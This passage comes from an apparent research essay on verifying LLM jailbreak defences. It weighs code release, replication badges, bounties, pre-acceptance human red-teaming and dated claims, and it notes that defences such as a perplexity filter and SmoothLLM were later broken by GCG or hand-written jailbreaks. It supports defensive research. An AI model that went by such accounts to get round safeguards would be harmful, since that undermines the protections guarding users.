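Requiring designers to release their code and trained models takes little effort and helps later testers. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The Sabre case shows that the rule should cover the exact version behind the published results, kept in an archive that nobody can quietly change. But access doesn't give anyone a reason to re-test a defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's test of SmoothLLM was inexpensive, yet it took two years to appear.

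*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) suggests that independent researchers submit replications to the journal or conference, which would then display a verification badge with the original article. This would reward checking, but it could also mislead readers. The perplexity filter, for example, would probably have earned a badge because its results replicate, and the badge might have made the filter look more secure than it was.

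Designers could also offer a bounty to anyone who breaks their defence. They would have to state exactly what counts as a break, and they would pay nothing if the defence held. A far smaller prize than the one in Nasr and colleagues' competition would have been enough for the perplexity filter, since anyone could have won it with a popular hand-written jailbreak. But the designers would set the terms, and if they had accepted only automatically generated strings, the prize might have gone unclaimed for some time. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence that a defence works if few people tried to win it.

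A conference could instead have independent testers attack a defence before accepting the paper. Li and colleagues' human testing of circuit breakers could take up to 360 hours per defence, but a shorter test would still be useful. At half an hour per request, one person could try twenty requests in ten hours. That would very likely have exposed the filter, and probably SmoothLLM's weakness against readable prompts on Vicuna. Ten hours is still a lot to ask of unpaid reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that polite requests are unlikely to improve reviewing and proposes a system of credits as an incentive. Conferences might start by testing only the defences they plan to feature in talks or consider for awards.

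Once somebody has broken a defence, Carlini and colleagues want later papers to cite the new, lower figure. A correction notice linked to the original would make that figure easier to find. Publishers can handle even full retractions in large numbers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that IEEE has done so since 2019, faster than the other publishers in the study, while ACM, another major computing publisher, seems to use retraction too little. The 2023 papers mostly described their experiments accurately, so retraction would have been wrong and a short note about the attacks that later succeeded would have been enough. Researchers can add such a note to their own preprint at any time for free, but they gain little by advertising the weaknesses of their work.

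The easiest remedy is for designers to date and limit their claims, for example by saying that a filter withstood GCG as released in July 2023, with the standard computing budget. Carlini and colleagues dated their own checklist, which lists the most common flaws "as of 18 February, 2019" and warns that these will change. Designers have a reason to resist, because reviewers find bold claims more attractive than modest ones, as Carlini observes in the Sabre paper. Jain and colleagues limited their claim anyway, but some later researchers dropped the limit when they cited it.

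These rules apply only to papers that are submitted. Perhaps neither filter paper was, in which case no reviewer had the chance to ask for another test.

Reviewers can still influence how other papers use a preprint. Under the 2019 checklist, researchers should check that a defence has not been broken before comparing their own with it, and reviewers can insist on this even if no conference accepted the earlier work. They can also check citations against the preprint itself. A reviewer of *Don't Say No*, for instance, could have noticed that the paper overstated the baseline result.
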